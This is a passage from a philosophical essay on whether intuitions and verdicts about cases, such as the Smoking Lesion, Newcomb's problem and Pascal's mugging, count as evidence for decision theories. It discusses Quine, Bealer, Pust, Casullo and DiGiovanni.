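Bealer, not Quine, formulated the three principles. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), Quine wrote that statements about the external world "face the tribunal of sense experience not individually but only as a corporate body", which is the idea behind holism. In "Epistemology Naturalized" (1969), he wrote that "whatever evidence there is for science is sensory evidence". This comes close to the principle of empiricism, but it concerns only evidence for science, so it excludes all other evidence only if there is nothing besides science to have evidence for. Quine was also less strict in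 practice. Bealer mentions passages in which Quine used intuitions to defend his theories of sets and some of his claims about language. Bealer leaves the interpretation of Quine to others and says that many of Quine's followers accept the three principles anyway.

### The attack on analytic truths

A defender of intuitions might agree that they are not observations but say that they reflect what words mean. "All bachelors are unmarried" seems to be true because of what "bachelor" means, so a speaker can know it without surveying bachelors. Philosophers call such truths analytic. If it were analytic that a rational agent smokes in the Smoking Lesion, a competent speaker's knowledge of English could explain her intuition about the case.

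In "Two Dogmas" Quine argued that nobody had explained what analytic truth is. "All bachelors are unmarried" becomes a truth of logic if we replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man", but only if the two expressions mean the same, so the explanation relies on synonymy. Dictionaries don't help, because they report synonymies that already exist. Another suggestion is that two expressions are synonymous if either can replace the other in any sentence without making a true sentence false. In a simple language, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" would pass this test, since every creature that has one has the other, yet they differ in meaning. Adding the word "necessarily" to the language would separate them, because it is not necessary that creatures with hearts have kidneys. But Quine thought that this kind of necessity makes sense only to someone who already understands analyticity.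 A further suggestion is that two sentences are synonymous if the same experiences would confirm them. Holism rules this out, because no sentence has its own set of confirming experiences.

Quine made an exception for explicitly introduced abbreviations, which he called "a really transparent case of synonymy created by definition", but nobody introduced the word "rational" in that way.

H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in 1956 that a distinction can be real even if nobody can define it without circularity. If a man says his neighbour's three-year-old understands advanced logic, people will not believe him. If he says the child is an adult, they will not understand him and will suspect he is using "adult" in a special sense. People largely agree about which new examples are like the first claim and which are like the second, so they are probably responding to a real difference.

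This is a good reply to Quine, but it does little to support the verdict on the Smoking Lesion. Causal decision theorists think that an evidential decision theorist who advises against smoking is wrong, but they have no trouble understanding him, whereas they would struggle to understand the man who calls a toddler an adult. So even if there are analytic truths, the verdicts that divide decision theorists do not seem to be among them.

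### The judgement that Susan should smoke

In the Smoking Lesion, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Most people judge that the agent, Susan, should smoke if she enjoys it. A psychologist could try to explain this judgment by what people have learned from long experience of trying to change things, which is that interfering with a sign of something does not change the thing itself. Pushing up the needle of a barometer, for example, doesn't bring sunshine. On this explanation, people think of the cigarette as they think of the needle. Refraining would deprive Susan of a pleasure without protecting her from cancer, so they quickly conclude that she should smoke.

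The psychologist could test this explanation by changing the story so that smoking does cause cancer and seeing whether people change their answer, or by giving the story to young children who know less about causes. But whatever she found, her explanation would not include the claim that Susan ought to smoke. A psychologist who accepted evidential decision theory, and thought that Susan ought to refrain, could give the same explanation of why most people disagree with her. The Quinean concludes that the judgement is evidence about the people who make it and not about what Susan should do.

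### The explanationist argument

Gilbert Harman made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of her thought includes a proton, which is why her observation supports her theory. Now suppose someone comes across children setting fire to a cat and immediately judges that this is wrong. Harman thought that to explain this judgement we need to know about the person's upbringing and moral outlook, but we don't need to assume that the act is wrong.

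Alvin Goldman applied similar reasoning to metaphysics. For example, people find it plausible that taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, although this implies that a single grain is a heap. Goldman suggested that people tend to sort things into two sharp categories and to put almost identical things in the same category. This tendency would explain why people find the claim plausible, whether or not it is true.

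Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions*, puts the two arguments into a common form, which applies to rational choice as easily as to morality:

1. Apart from claims about which judgements she makes, a person is justified in believing only claims that are part of the best explanation of her making those judgements.
2. Claims about what it is rational to choose are not part of that explanation.
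3. So she is not justified in believing any claims about what it is rational to choose.

The argument depends on a distinction between making a judgement and what one judges. If Susan ought to smoke, as people judge, causal decision theory can explain why she ought to, because smoking has better effects than refraining. But this does not explain why people judge that she ought to smoke, and only that kind of explanation counts in the argument.

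One response is to deny the second premise. Nicholas Sturgeon argued that the wrongness of burning the cat does help to explain the judgement, because if the children had been doing something harmless, the observer would not have thought it wrong. Similarly, if smoking did cause cancer in Susan's story, most people would stop recommending it. Pust objects that these comparisons change the act. Testing whether its wrongness matters would require removing the wrongness while keeping the act the same, which seems impossible. Moreover, the smoking comparison shows only that people's judgements respond to what causes what in the story. An evidential decision theorist can accept this and still deny that the causal facts settle what Susan should do.

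### Pust's reply

Pust rejects the first premise, the explanatory requirement on justified belief, and considers how someone might support it. A defender might find it obviously true, but Pust and many others do not. Or she might argue that it fits particular cases in which people are clearly justified or unjustified in believing something. It fits beliefs about protons and tables, but many beliefs about logic, morality and justification seem just as well justified and do not meet the requirement. In both arguments she would also be using the content of her intuitions as evidence, although the requirement permits her to use only the fact that she has them.

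Someone who uses the explanationist argument might accept its main premise without arguing for it. The premise is that, except for claims about which judgements people make, a person is justified in believing a claim only if it helps to explain why people judge as they do. Pust applies this requirement to itself. It is a claim about when beliefs are justified, so the exception doesn't cover it, and it seems no more likely to explain people's judgements than the claim that burning the cat is wrong. Anyone who uses the argument must therefore admit that, by her own standard, she is not justified in believing its main premise. Pust concludes only that nobody can consistently rely on the premise, not that it is false.

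A sceptic could answer that she need not believe the requirement herself. She could assume for the sake of argument that intuitions are evidence, point out that the requirement is intuitive, and conclude that intuitions undermine themselves. Pust replies that the requirement is not intuitive enough for this. Even if it has some appeal, people have many stronger intuitions that conflict with it, and someone who counts intuitions as evidence must count them all.

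Pust's reply succeeds against the general premise, but few critics need one that strong. Goldman told Pust that he does not accept it, and in one of his papers he proposes a weaker rule, that there is a presumption against an intuition if one can fully explain it without assuming it is true. Pust thinks this rule has the same problem. A critic can also avoid general rules and give a specific reason to distrust particular judgements, such as evidence that they change with irrelevant wording. Pust accepts that such selective scepticism is possible, provided the critic's reason doesn't apply equally to intuitions about justification.

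A follower of Quine can also defend the requirement as advice that has helped people make accurate predictions, since Quine regarded norms of inquiry as a kind of engineering. This defense does not rely on an intuition, but the follower still has to explain why someone with a different goal, such as finding out what Susan should do, ought to take the advice.

### Calibrating an instrument

Robert Cummins made a different objection in 1998, that philosophers should check their intuitions before relying on them, as Galileo could check his telescope. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his critics could reasonably ask whether the telescope was producing them. He could answer by pointing it at distant buildings and then walking over to see whether they looked as it had shown them. But to check intuitions about rational choice, philosophers would need some other way to find out which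 choices are rational. If they had one, they would not need intuitions, and without one they cannot tell whether their intuitions are accurate, so they should not trust them.

The usual reply is that perception could not meet this demand either. Galileo checked his telescope with his eyes, and someone might check her eyes with her hands, but nobody can check all her senses without using any of them. Bealer holds that neither vision nor touch needs confirmation from another source to be evidence. Pust finds it odd that Goldman asks for independent evidence that intuitions are reliable, because Goldman is the best-known defender of reliabilism, the view that beliefs are justified if they come from a reliable process. The simplest version of reliabilism does not also require the believer to have evidence that the process is reliable.

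This reply defeats the demand that every source of evidence pass an independent test before anyone uses it. Perception still has an advantage, because people can check one sense against another. A person who sees a step expects to feel it under her foot, and she would notice if sight and touch regularly disagreed. People can also check their intuitions about probability by counting outcomes.

Observing thousands of people in Susan's position would not settle what she should do. Researchers would learn how many of the smokers and non-smokers got cancer, and how much pleasure the smokers had. But causal and evidential decision theorists would expect the same figures and would still disagree about what they mean for her choice.

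A milder version of Cummins's objection therefore survives. When philosophers' verdicts conflict and there is no way to check them, as with Newcomb's problem, it seems reasonable to trust those verdicts less. It is reasonable to treat two thermometers the same way if they give different readings in the same room and nobody can find a third.

### Bealer's argument from starting points

Pust and the critics of Cummins defend intuitions against particular arguments. Bealer makes the more ambitious claim that empiricists cannot do without intuitions as evidence. In his usual example, a man drives for miles past what look like sheep but are really white poodles. He believes that there is a sheep in the field, and by luck there is one, hidden behind the dogs. His belief is true and justified, but he does not seem to know that it is true. Bealer thinks that this intuition and others like it are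 the evidence against defining knowledge as justified true belief.

According to the argument from starting points, an empiricist must decide what counts as an observation, a theory or a simple explanation before she can apply her own principles. She must also explain why seeing something is an observation while remembering it is not. Bealer says empiricists answer such questions by consulting their intuitions, so they use evidence they claim to reject.

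An empiricist might reply that she uses intuitions to formulate her theory but not to justify it. Bealer then asks whether her intuitions about her starting points, such as what counts as an observation and which claims are consistent, are reliable. If they are not, she will use the same faulty judgements to look for her mistakes. People can often correct a more limited fault, as when someone with astigmatism misjudges shapes and discovers this from her other observations. If the empiricist's intuitions are reliable, then whatever makes them reliable should also make her intuitions about evidence reliable, and Bealer claims that people have many intuitions to the effect that intuitions are evidence.

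Casullo (2012), in *Intuition, Thought Experiments, and the A Priori*, replies that many empiricists have no such intuitions about evidence and find intuition mysterious. He also thinks that an empiricist can use intuitions freely as long as they come from experience. Bealer excludes this by definition, because he is concerned only with intuitions whose content seems necessary. A claim of logic may seem as if it could not have been false, whereas the belief that a house will fall if somebody digs away the ground beneath it does not. But Casullo points out that we can't tell from a feeling of necessity which mental process produced it or whether experience played a part, and that only empirical research could show this.

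Hilary Kornblith, who also follows Quine on this, holds that experience does play a part. He accepts that intuitions are evidence, but thinks they depend on background knowledge that people cannot detect by introspection. They would then resemble a birdwatcher's ability to recognise a hawk at a glance. Casullo says this is also unproven, because Kornblith would need empirical evidence that background knowledge affects these intuitions and that the knowledge comes from experience.

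Kornblith's view fits part of the judgement about Susan. Experience can teach people that acting on a sign does not change what it indicates. It is much less clear how experience could teach them that a rational agent should ignore the bad news her act would give her.

Shaffer and Warnick (2004), in *Bursting Bealer's Bubble*, charge that the starting points argument begs the question against Quine by assuming foundationalism. Foundationalism is the view that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, and that all other justified beliefs rest on them. Quine rejected this view, preferring the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of inquirers to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, replacing one plank while standing on the others.

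A holist could use the history of thermometers to turn the comparison against Bealer. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted thermometers partly because the readings agreed with what they felt. Later they used thermometers to correct their sense of touch, which misleads a person who puts a warm hand and a cold hand into the same bucket of water. If starting points can change in this way, errors in them need not last. Bealer seems to assume that the earliest judgements support all the later ones when he claims that nobody could repair such errors.

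That is a fair objection to one side of Bealer's dilemma, but the underlying difficulty remains. Someone who revises her beliefs has to judge that two of them conflict, or that one theory is simpler than another, and Quine's principles do not explain what entitles her to trust those judgements. She can revise any of them later, but only by relying on other judgements of the same kind.

### Bealer's argument from epistemic norms

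According to Bealer, people ordinarily justify their beliefs by appealing to observation, memory, testimony and intuition. Empiricists would stop counting intuition as evidence. Bealer compares them to visualists, imaginary people who accept evidence from sight but not from touch or hearing. Visualism is plainly arbitrary, and he asks how empiricism is any better.

An empiricist could say that her theory counts itself as justified and its rivals as unjustified. But a visualist, who accepts only visual experience as evidence, could have a theory that does the same, and the result would be a stalemate. The empiricist therefore has to use the ordinary standards by which people reject a source of evidence. Reading tea leaves fails those standards because one reader's results are inconsistent, other readers do not corroborate them, and experience does not confirm the predictions. Bealer thinks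 intuition does well by comparison because a person's intuitions mostly fit together, other people share most of her elementary intuitions about logic and mathematics, and experience rarely contradicts them.

People can also test a source of evidence by building the best theory they can without it, then rejecting the source if that theory implies it is unreliable. This would be a good way to challenge a political leader whose pronouncements people treat as evidence, even if he carefully avoids saying anything that could be disproved, but a bad way for a visualist, who counts only vision as evidence, to challenge touch. Bealer explains that the leader's word is intuitively a less basic source than experience, while touch is as basic as vision. He adds that intuition seems as basic as experience, so the empiricist may not use this method against it.

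Casullo answers that the leader's followers might find him as basic a source as their own eyes. They could then keep him as a source by Bealer's standards, and Bealer would face a stalemate of his own. An empiricist who does not find intuition as basic as experience could also use Bealer's method to reject it. Casullo adds that philosophers do not settle such questions by asking what seems basic. When they argue about whether testimony is a basic source, for example, they compare it with perception and ask whether people could justify trusting it in any other way.

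These objections show that Bealer has not refuted empiricism on terms that an empiricist must accept. His comparison with visualism still has some force, because an empiricist who cannot say what is wrong with intuition has no better reason for excluding it than the visualist has for excluding touch. Both sides can make progress by applying the test of consistency, corroboration and confirmation. Casullo recommends that defenders of intuition stop trying to refute empiricism by argument alone and instead investigate empirically how often intuitions conflict, whether they are reliable and what would explain their reliability.

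### Bealer's argument from terms of appraisal

Bealer also applies Quine's principles to themselves, much as Pust later did with the explanatory requirement. The principles contain the words "justified", "simplest" and "prima facie evidence". Scientists may use these words when they discuss their work, but Bealer argues that the simplest formulations of physics and biology do not need them. A Quinean also cannot define the words in scientific terms, because she has rejected the notion of sameness of meaning that such a definition requires. Her three principles therefore do not belong to natural science, and by her own standard she is not justified in believing them.

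The Quinean could look for a scientific substitute for the ordinary word "justification". Suppose she describes a complicated pattern of brain activity and behaviour, calls it J, and shows that people stand in relation J to the theories of natural science. Bealer asks why this should interest anyone who wants to know whether those theories are justified. To make it relevant, the Quinean would have to say that J is justification, or is like it in the right way, and that would use the ordinary word again. Otherwise, J is one of infinitely many predicates a logician could construct, some of which would apply to absurd theories.

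The Harvard seminar handout *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 1)* (2007) raises the major worry that this argument does not seem to apply to empiricists who don't share Quine's scepticism about meaning. Casullo makes the same point and says that most empiricists now reject that scepticism. They think that scientists should decide whether their theories need the notion of meaning, and that philosophers cannot rule the notion out beforehand.

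Empiricists who respond this way give up part of the Quinean objection. If words have meanings that people can state in definitions, some intuitions may report those meanings, and Quine's attack on analyticity no longer rules that out. These empiricists can still object to a verdict such as the one about Susan, but they have to show that it does not follow from what "rational" means.

### Verdicts about Newcomb's problem

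Even if Bealer is right that intuitions are a basic source of evidence, they can still conflict, as the testimony of two witnesses can, and their status as evidence does not settle which theory is correct. Bealer's arguments also mostly concern elementary intuitions about logic, evidence and explanation, which anyone needs in order to reason at all. Intuitions about Newcomb's problem are not essential in this way, since people can do science and make almost all their everyday decisions without an opinion about it.

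Verdicts about the problem may not even be intuitions in Bealer's sense. He distinguishes intuition from common sense, and his examples of common sense include the judgement that it is unwise to build houses on a flood plain. He says that we have no intuitions about such matters. This would exclude much of what decision theorists appeal to, including the common-sense judgements that Neal relies on to make Newcomb's problem realistic. A defender could reply that the verdict on Susan is different. Her story specifies everything that matters about her beliefs, her desires and the causes of cancer. If she ought to smoke, anyone in exactly her position ought to, so the verdict may seem necessarily true.

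Bealer also says it is unclear whether people have genuine intuitions about what is unconditionally good or right, and he suspects that emotions and desires are involved when they disagree. He accepts that if such intuitions exist and conflict widely, they may no longer count as evidence, though intuitions about logic still would. He has moral and aesthetic judgements in mind and does not discuss rational choice. But "Susan ought to smoke" is closer to a moral judgement than to a law of logic, at least in form.

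Shaffer (2007), in *Bealer on the Autonomy of Philosophical and Scientific Knowledge*, raises a further problem for Bealer, who thinks that most philosophical knowledge is of necessary truths. Shaffer argues that many norms, including norms in decision theory, rest on contingent claims about what a more perfect version of a person would do. One example is the claim that a person with unlimited memory and computing power would believe everything that follows from her beliefs, but she might not if she existed for only a tiny fraction of a second. A decision theorist could avoid the problem by defining an ideal agent as one who always chooses correctly, but then a causal decision theorist who says that an ideal agent two-boxes is only repeating her theory.

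The greatest difficulty is disagreement. Bealer usually deals with conflicting intuitions by describing them more carefully. For example, it seems that there are fewer odd numbers than whole numbers, because the even ones are missing. It also seems that there are just as many, because one can pair them off without leaving any out. Both intuitions are correct once one separates two meanings of "fewer". Someone might try the same with Newcomb's problem, and say that two-boxing is rational in the sense of causing the better result, while one-boxing is rational in the sense of being a sign of the better result. Both sides can accept both claims, but the agent still has to decide whether to take the second box, and the two intuitions no longer help her. Casullo finds the same pattern in a dispute about knowledge, where distinguishing two senses of a term makes both sides right and leaves them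 in a stalemate.

Bealer's explanation of why intuitions are reliable leads to a similar result. He holds that people who fully possess a concept will, in good enough conditions, tend to have correct intuitions about how it applies. *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* (2007), a second handout from the Harvard seminar, describes his example of a woman who starts using the word "multigon" for figures with five or more straight sides. She has never considered whether triangles are multigons, and when she does, her intuition shows which concept she had all along. If triangles seem to her to be multigons, the word covers every closed figure with straight sides. Otherwise it covers only those with at least five.

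One objection in the handout is that Bealer's account vindicates people's present intuitions only if they already fully possess the relevant concepts. That is hard to establish for rational choice. If experienced one-boxers and two-boxers all fully grasped the same concept, then on Bealer's account we would expect their intuitions to agree after so many years of reflection. Since they don't, either some of these philosophers grasp the concept incompletely or they are using different concepts. We cannot tell from their intuitions about the boxes which philosophers have the incomplete grasp, or which concept should guide the agent's choice.

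## Whether verdicts about cases can support principles

One response to the conflict over Newcomb's problem is to stop treating verdicts as evidence but keep relying on intuitions about what makes a choice good. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, defends a position of this kind in *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026).

DiGiovanni begins with a friend who spent the weekend playing a dice game at a casino. The friend had never played it before and found the rules too complicated to work out the odds. Playing just seemed like the right choice, so the friend concluded that the winning outcomes must be fairly probable. This reasoning is backwards, because the probabilities should determine whether to play. DiGiovanni thinks decision theorists make the same mistake when they adopt a theory because it gives the verdicts they find intuitive.

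Some of them do describe their work this way. Kment wants an account that gets all cases right, and DiGiovanni quotes a 2010 paper by the philosopher Rachael Briggs in which CDT "yields the right answer" in the Smoking Lesion. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, FDT and a related theory superseded an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's because that theory fails on certain dilemmas.

### What a verdict claims

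DiGiovanni uses "reason" to mean a consideration about the situation that makes an act worth choosing. Judging that one should choose A means judging that there are decisive reasons for A. So if anything justifies choosing A, it must be those reasons, and the intuition that one should choose A adds nothing to them.

Reasons are different, in his view, because calling something a reason does not imply that there is a deeper reason behind it. One of his examples is that an agent should prefer A to B if A would certainly cause better consequences. This seems right, and that impression doesn't clearly depend on any other intuition. Verdicts can still help people discover such reasons, but people then have to judge whether the reasons are good.

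This is close to the view that principle intuitions can justify a theory and verdict intuitions cannot, but it differs because a reason can concern a single case, such as the fact that an agent's twin is certain to cooperate if and only if she does, and a general rule can be no more than a collection of verdicts. "Take one box whenever a reliable predictor has filled the boxes" is general, but it does not explain what is good about taking one box. DiGiovanni therefore has the same objection to versions of reflective equilibrium in which verdicts are supposed to support principles directly.

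The argument has a gap, because people can have evidence that a reason exists without knowing what it is. If a doctor tells a patient to stop taking a drug, the patient has good grounds to think there is a decisive reason to stop, even if the doctor doesn't explain it. A verdict intuition could provide the same kind of evidence if it were reliable enough. DiGiovanni recognises this possibility and treats it separately.

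### Expressions and predictors

In a companion post, *When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways of appealing to an intuition. One is to use it as a predictor, because we think it correlates with something we want to know. A chess grandmaster's feeling that White is winning is good evidence that White is winning, because he has studied many positions and learned how the games ended. A beginner's feeling is poor evidence because he hasn't done this.

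Someone may instead report an intuition to express how compelling she finds a norm. One of DiGiovanni's examples is the principle of indifference, under which people should give possible outcomes equal probabilities if they know nothing that distinguishes the outcomes. Someone who calls unequal probabilities arbitrary is not predicting anything, so DiGiovanni thinks it is a category error to ask how reliable her intuition is.

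Suppose a person would divert a trolley towards one person to save five, but finds it counterintuitive that someone should push a man off a footbridge to stop it. By calling this counterintuitive, she may mean that there is probably some deeper difference between the cases that she can't yet describe. This is a prediction, so we can ask how often such predictions turn out to be right. Or she may mean that pushing is wrong even if there is no deeper difference. DiGiovanni has little sympathy for this second claim, because anyone who makes it rejects the demand for a reason.

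The distinction exempts intuitions about reasons from questions about reliability only on some views of what norms are. Normative realists believe that there are facts about what people ought to do, whatever anyone thinks about them. DiGiovanni notes that, for a realist, expressing how compelling a norm seems is supposed to be the same as using the intuition to predict the normative truth. A realist can therefore ask how reliable her intuition about dominance is, just as she can ask about her verdict on Newcomb's problem. An anti-realist can avoid the question, but if two anti-realists find different reasons compelling, it is hard to say that either has made a mistake. A commenter on *How to not do decision theory backwards* objected that reflective equilibrium seems to imply anti-realism, because people have different intuitions. People also have different intuitions about reasons, so the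 same objection seems to apply to DiGiovanni's own method.

A commenter on the companion post suggested that intuitions about principles concern the meanings of words, which speakers already know. If "there is no reason to give these outcomes different probabilities" just means that they are equally probable, people can know the principle of indifference by understanding the words. DiGiovanni replied that the principle is about what it is right to believe. He argued that someone who understands the word "bad" but doesn't see why suffering is bad is making a normative error, whereas someone who understands "bachelor" but doesn't see why bachelors are unmarried is making a semantic one. This is a good reply, but he cannot then use the commenter's simple explanation of why intuitions about principles would be accurate.

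### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is a problem about tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. In DiGiovanni's version, a stranger approaches a woman who is about to donate $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation. He says that if she gives him the money instead, he will roll a trillion-sided die and, if it lands on seven, turn the accessible universe into a utopia. He proves that everything he says is accurate. DiGiovanni expects most readers to feel that she should refuse.

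Suppose her donation would save one life, which is worth 1 to her, and the utopia is worth U. Paying the stranger then has an expected utility of U divided by a trillion, so she should pay if the utopia is worth more than a trillion lives. If her utilities have no upper limit, then however long the odds, some prize would be valuable enough that she should pay. But if nothing can be worth more than a billion lives to her, paying is worth at most a thousandth of a life, and she should refuse. A theorist who feels sure that she should refuse may therefore conclude that rational agents have bounded utility functions.

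DiGiovanni thinks this reasoning is backwards. Utilities are supposed to represent how much the woman values each outcome, and those values are her reasons for choosing. To justify a bound, she would have to think about what makes lives and utopias valuable, and conclude that a utopia is not a trillion times better than saving a life. Otherwise the bound only records her refusals. A bound of a billion lives is low enough for this stranger, but she might need a lower bound to refuse another who offered a one-in-a-million chance, and she could keep adjusting it until it implied that every refusal was right.

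Many decision theorists would object to this account of utility. On the orthodox approach, a representation theorem constructs an agent's utilities from her preferences, including her preferences between gambles. The woman's refusal then helps determine her utility function, so using it to find the bound isn't backwards. DiGiovanni knows this and rejects the orthodox approach, so this part of his argument will only convince people who share his view of what utilities are. But the orthodox approach doesn't show that the woman ought to refuse, either. Another person who paid, and whose other preferences were consistent with paying, would have a different utility function and would not be irrational according to the theory.

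DiGiovanni prefers Russell and Isaacs's argument for bounded utilities, which doesn't rely on the verdict about the mugger. They argue that maximising expected utility with an unbounded utility function violates a form of the sure-thing principle. Roughly, the principle says that if an agent would prefer A to B however some uncertain matter turned out, she should prefer A before she finds out. DiGiovanni says that if no argument of this kind worked, he might still refuse to pay, but he would have to admit that this was irrational.

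### Cooperating with a copy

DiGiovanni also discusses the Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, in which EDT and FDT recommend cooperating and CDT recommends defecting. He has a strong intuition that she should cooperate. He also has a strong intuition that the agent in the Smoking Lesion should smoke, and he thinks this is because choosing well is not a matter of "managing the news", meaning choosing an act because it would be evidence of something good.

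The reason for cooperating seems to be that the twin is certain to cooperate if and only if the agent does, although neither can influence the other. But cooperating for that reason looks like managing the news. DiGiovanni concludes that he has to decide whether the certainty of matching choices could justify cooperation in some other way. If it couldn't, and the independent case for EDT is good enough, he may have to accept managing the news after all.

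According to FDT, the agent should think of herself as a decision procedure that runs in both rooms, so that in a sense she settles both choices. FDT recommends both smoking and cooperating, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presents it as solving the counterexamples to CDT and to EDT. DiGiovanni asks whether he really is a procedure, since he seems to be "just, well, a human." There may be good arguments that he is a procedure. But if he accepts that view because it makes cooperation rational, he can't then use it to justify cooperating.

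FDT's picture of the agent as a procedure explains two verdicts that are otherwise hard to reconcile. A defender of FDT could compare this to physics, where scientists accept particles they cannot see because the particles explain their data. But a physicist's data depend on the particles, as Harman's example of the vapour trail illustrates. Being procedures is probably not what makes people want to cooperate with their copies. They may only be applying habits of cooperation they learned from dealing with friends and relatives.

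Others have the opposite intuition. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes that the rational choice is to defect, and calls FDT's recommendations in such cases "insane". He has the same reaction to blackmail cases, where FDT can recommend refusing to pay $1 to avoid ruin because blackmailers who predict people well tend to leave those who refuse alone. Schwarz admits that neither he nor FDT's defenders can prove their verdict from neutral premises.

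But Schwarz also gives a reason for paying: the threat has already arrived, and the victim can no longer avoid it. DiGiovanni thinks decision theorists should examine claims of this kind. They don't have to agree on what a blackmail victim should do before asking whether an agent should consider only the options still open to her.

DiGiovanni mentions other arguments that do not start from verdicts. Joe Carlsmith suggests that managing the news seems less objectionable if physics determines both the past and the future, because seeing oneself as making a difference to the past is then no stranger than seeing oneself as making a difference to the future. *Notes on Can you control the past*, a set of comments addressed to Carlsmith, attributes his remaining sense that such control would be magical to a faulty framing of the situation. Wolfgang Spohn argues that someone deliberating in front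 of Newcomb's boxes may be discovering that she was committed to taking one box all along. If that earlier commitment caused the prediction, even CDT recommends one-boxing. Spohn concedes that it sounds strange for someone to be committed to a choice she has never thought about.

These arguments are more informative than an exchange of verdicts, because an opponent can say which step she rejects. But they have not produced agreement, and each relies at some point on a claim about agents that we must accept just because it seems plausible.

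### Principles and familiar cases

DiGiovanni's position would be hard to defend if people believed principles only because of the cases they cover. In his comments on other posts, he quotes a reply from the moral philosopher Howard Nye, who says that thinking about cases may first suggest a principle, but that the principle can be plausible in its own right once it is clearly stated.

This fits the example of the student who decides not to study because he will either pass or fail anyway. His mistake leads people to restrict the dominance principle, but the verdict that he is mistaken doesn't justify the restriction. The justification is that studying affects whether he passes, which anyone can understand. It is less clear that people would keep a principle that conflicted with nearly all their verdicts if they could find nothing wrong with those verdicts. If they would give it up, the cases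 must do more than suggest principles. Philosophers of knowledge have long asked how anyone could find the right criteria for knowledge without first assuming that some particular claims are known. DiGiovanni's answer is to reflect on the reasons themselves, which seems so obvious to him that he worries he has missed something.

Horwich's point about familiar cases raises a further difficulty, which is that EDT and CDT can agree about such cases. Suppose that another student thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 50% chance if she doesn't, and that studying is correlated with passing only because it helps. EDT uses the probability of passing given each act, and CDT uses the probability that each act would lead to a pass. Here both probabilities are 0.9 for studying and 0.5 for not studying, so the verdict that she should study would support the two theories equally. It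 would count against some other theories, such as the rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as an example of a bad decision theory.

People get plenty of feedback on decisions like the student's, so their verdicts about them are probably reliable, but these verdicts do not favor either CDT or EDT. Verdicts about Newcomb's problem and the Smoking Lesion can, but people have no experience of such cases.

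The same difficulty may affect principles, such as the seemingly obvious one that an agent should prefer whatever would certainly cause better consequences. In everyday life, the act that causes the better outcome is also the one that is better news. A person who learned the principle from ordinary decisions would therefore have had no occasion to notice whether an act matters because it causes a good outcome or because it indicates one. DiGiovanni can reply that the principle is compelling on reflection, however one came to believe it. That may be so, but evidential decision theorists also reflect on it and are not convinced.

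Horwich rejects CDT for reasons that do not depend on verdicts about cases like Newcomb's problem. He argues that CDT is more complex than EDT, that it has an arbitrary bias about time, and that it separates what an agent ought to do from what she ought to hope for. For example, a causal decision theorist takes both of Newcomb's boxes, although she would be delighted to learn that she was going to take only one.

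He also objects that CDT implies that in some situations every possible act would be irrational. A standard example is Death in Damascus. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow, and she knows he has correctly predicted whether she will be there or in Aleppo. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. If she expects to stay, she thinks Death will be in Damascus, so CDT recommends fleeing. If she expects to flee, it recommends staying. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defended CDT, accepted that whatever she does will turn out to be wrong. Joyce instead proposes that she deliberate until neither act looks better, which happens when she is 50.05% confident that she will stay.

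Causal decision theorists do not have to accept that these are faults. They can say that treating the past and the future differently isn't arbitrary, because acts have effects only in the future. So the disagreement about cases reappears as a disagreement about principles, although what each side believes is now clearer.

### Verdicts as signs of unstated reasons

Even if a verdict is not itself a reason, a strong one may be a sign of reasons that nobody has yet stated. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen treats a verdict this way. He discusses an argument that we have no idea whether it is better to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation or to the Make-a-Wish Foundation, because we cannot weigh the long-term consequences without being arbitrary. He can't immediately refute the argument, but he is inclined to reject its conclusion and infer that one of its premises is false.

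DiGiovanni thinks anyone who relies on a verdict in this way needs to show that such verdicts have a good track record. People often have an intuition about a case and soon find an easily stated reason for it, such as the reason against managing the news, which gives them some feedback. But once people have thought hard about a case, a verdict would have to indicate a reason that takes years to put into words, and they have much less experience of finding reasons like that. DiGiovanni says he can't think of many examples of it.

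One possible example is a gambling problem that Nicolas Bernoulli posed in 1713. In a common version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected prize (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), so the expected prize is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli argued in a 1738 paper that this is because an extra sum of money is worth less to a person the richer she is. People had the right verdict about the game long before most of them could have given that reason.

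But one success does not show that such verdicts are reliable in general. The gambler's fallacy also feels right, but there is no good reason behind it. *The “unreliability” of epistemic intuitions* similarly distinguishes being right more often than wrong from being trustworthy. Someone whose verdicts were correct in 95% of decisions might still do no better than chance on the unusual cases that divide decision theorists.

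Philosophers could try to establish a track record for intuitions. A reader commenting on *When intuitions are useful* suggests testing intuitions where there is another way to find the answer, and then relying on them elsewhere. DiGiovanni would welcome well-designed studies of how often people's verdicts agree with reasons they discover only later. Such a study would be hard to do for Newcomb's problem, because the researchers would have to agree on which reasons were good.

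Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that FDT's odd recommendations are a sign that it will do badly in some fair problem nobody has thought of yet. This prediction is easier to test than some others, because critics could try to construct such a problem and compare the results, provided both sides agreed on what made it fair.

### Money pumps

DiGiovanni suggests that his reasoning may also undermine most money-pump arguments, a common defense of transitivity. Suppose a woman prefers a mug to a lamp, the lamp to a clock, and the clock to the mug. She owns the mug. A trader offers her the clock in exchange for the mug and $1, and she accepts because she prefers the clock. She then pays $1 to exchange the clock for the lamp, and another $1 to exchange the lamp for the mug. She now has the mug again and $3 less, and the trader can repeat the same offers. The usual conclusion is that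 her preferences were irrational.

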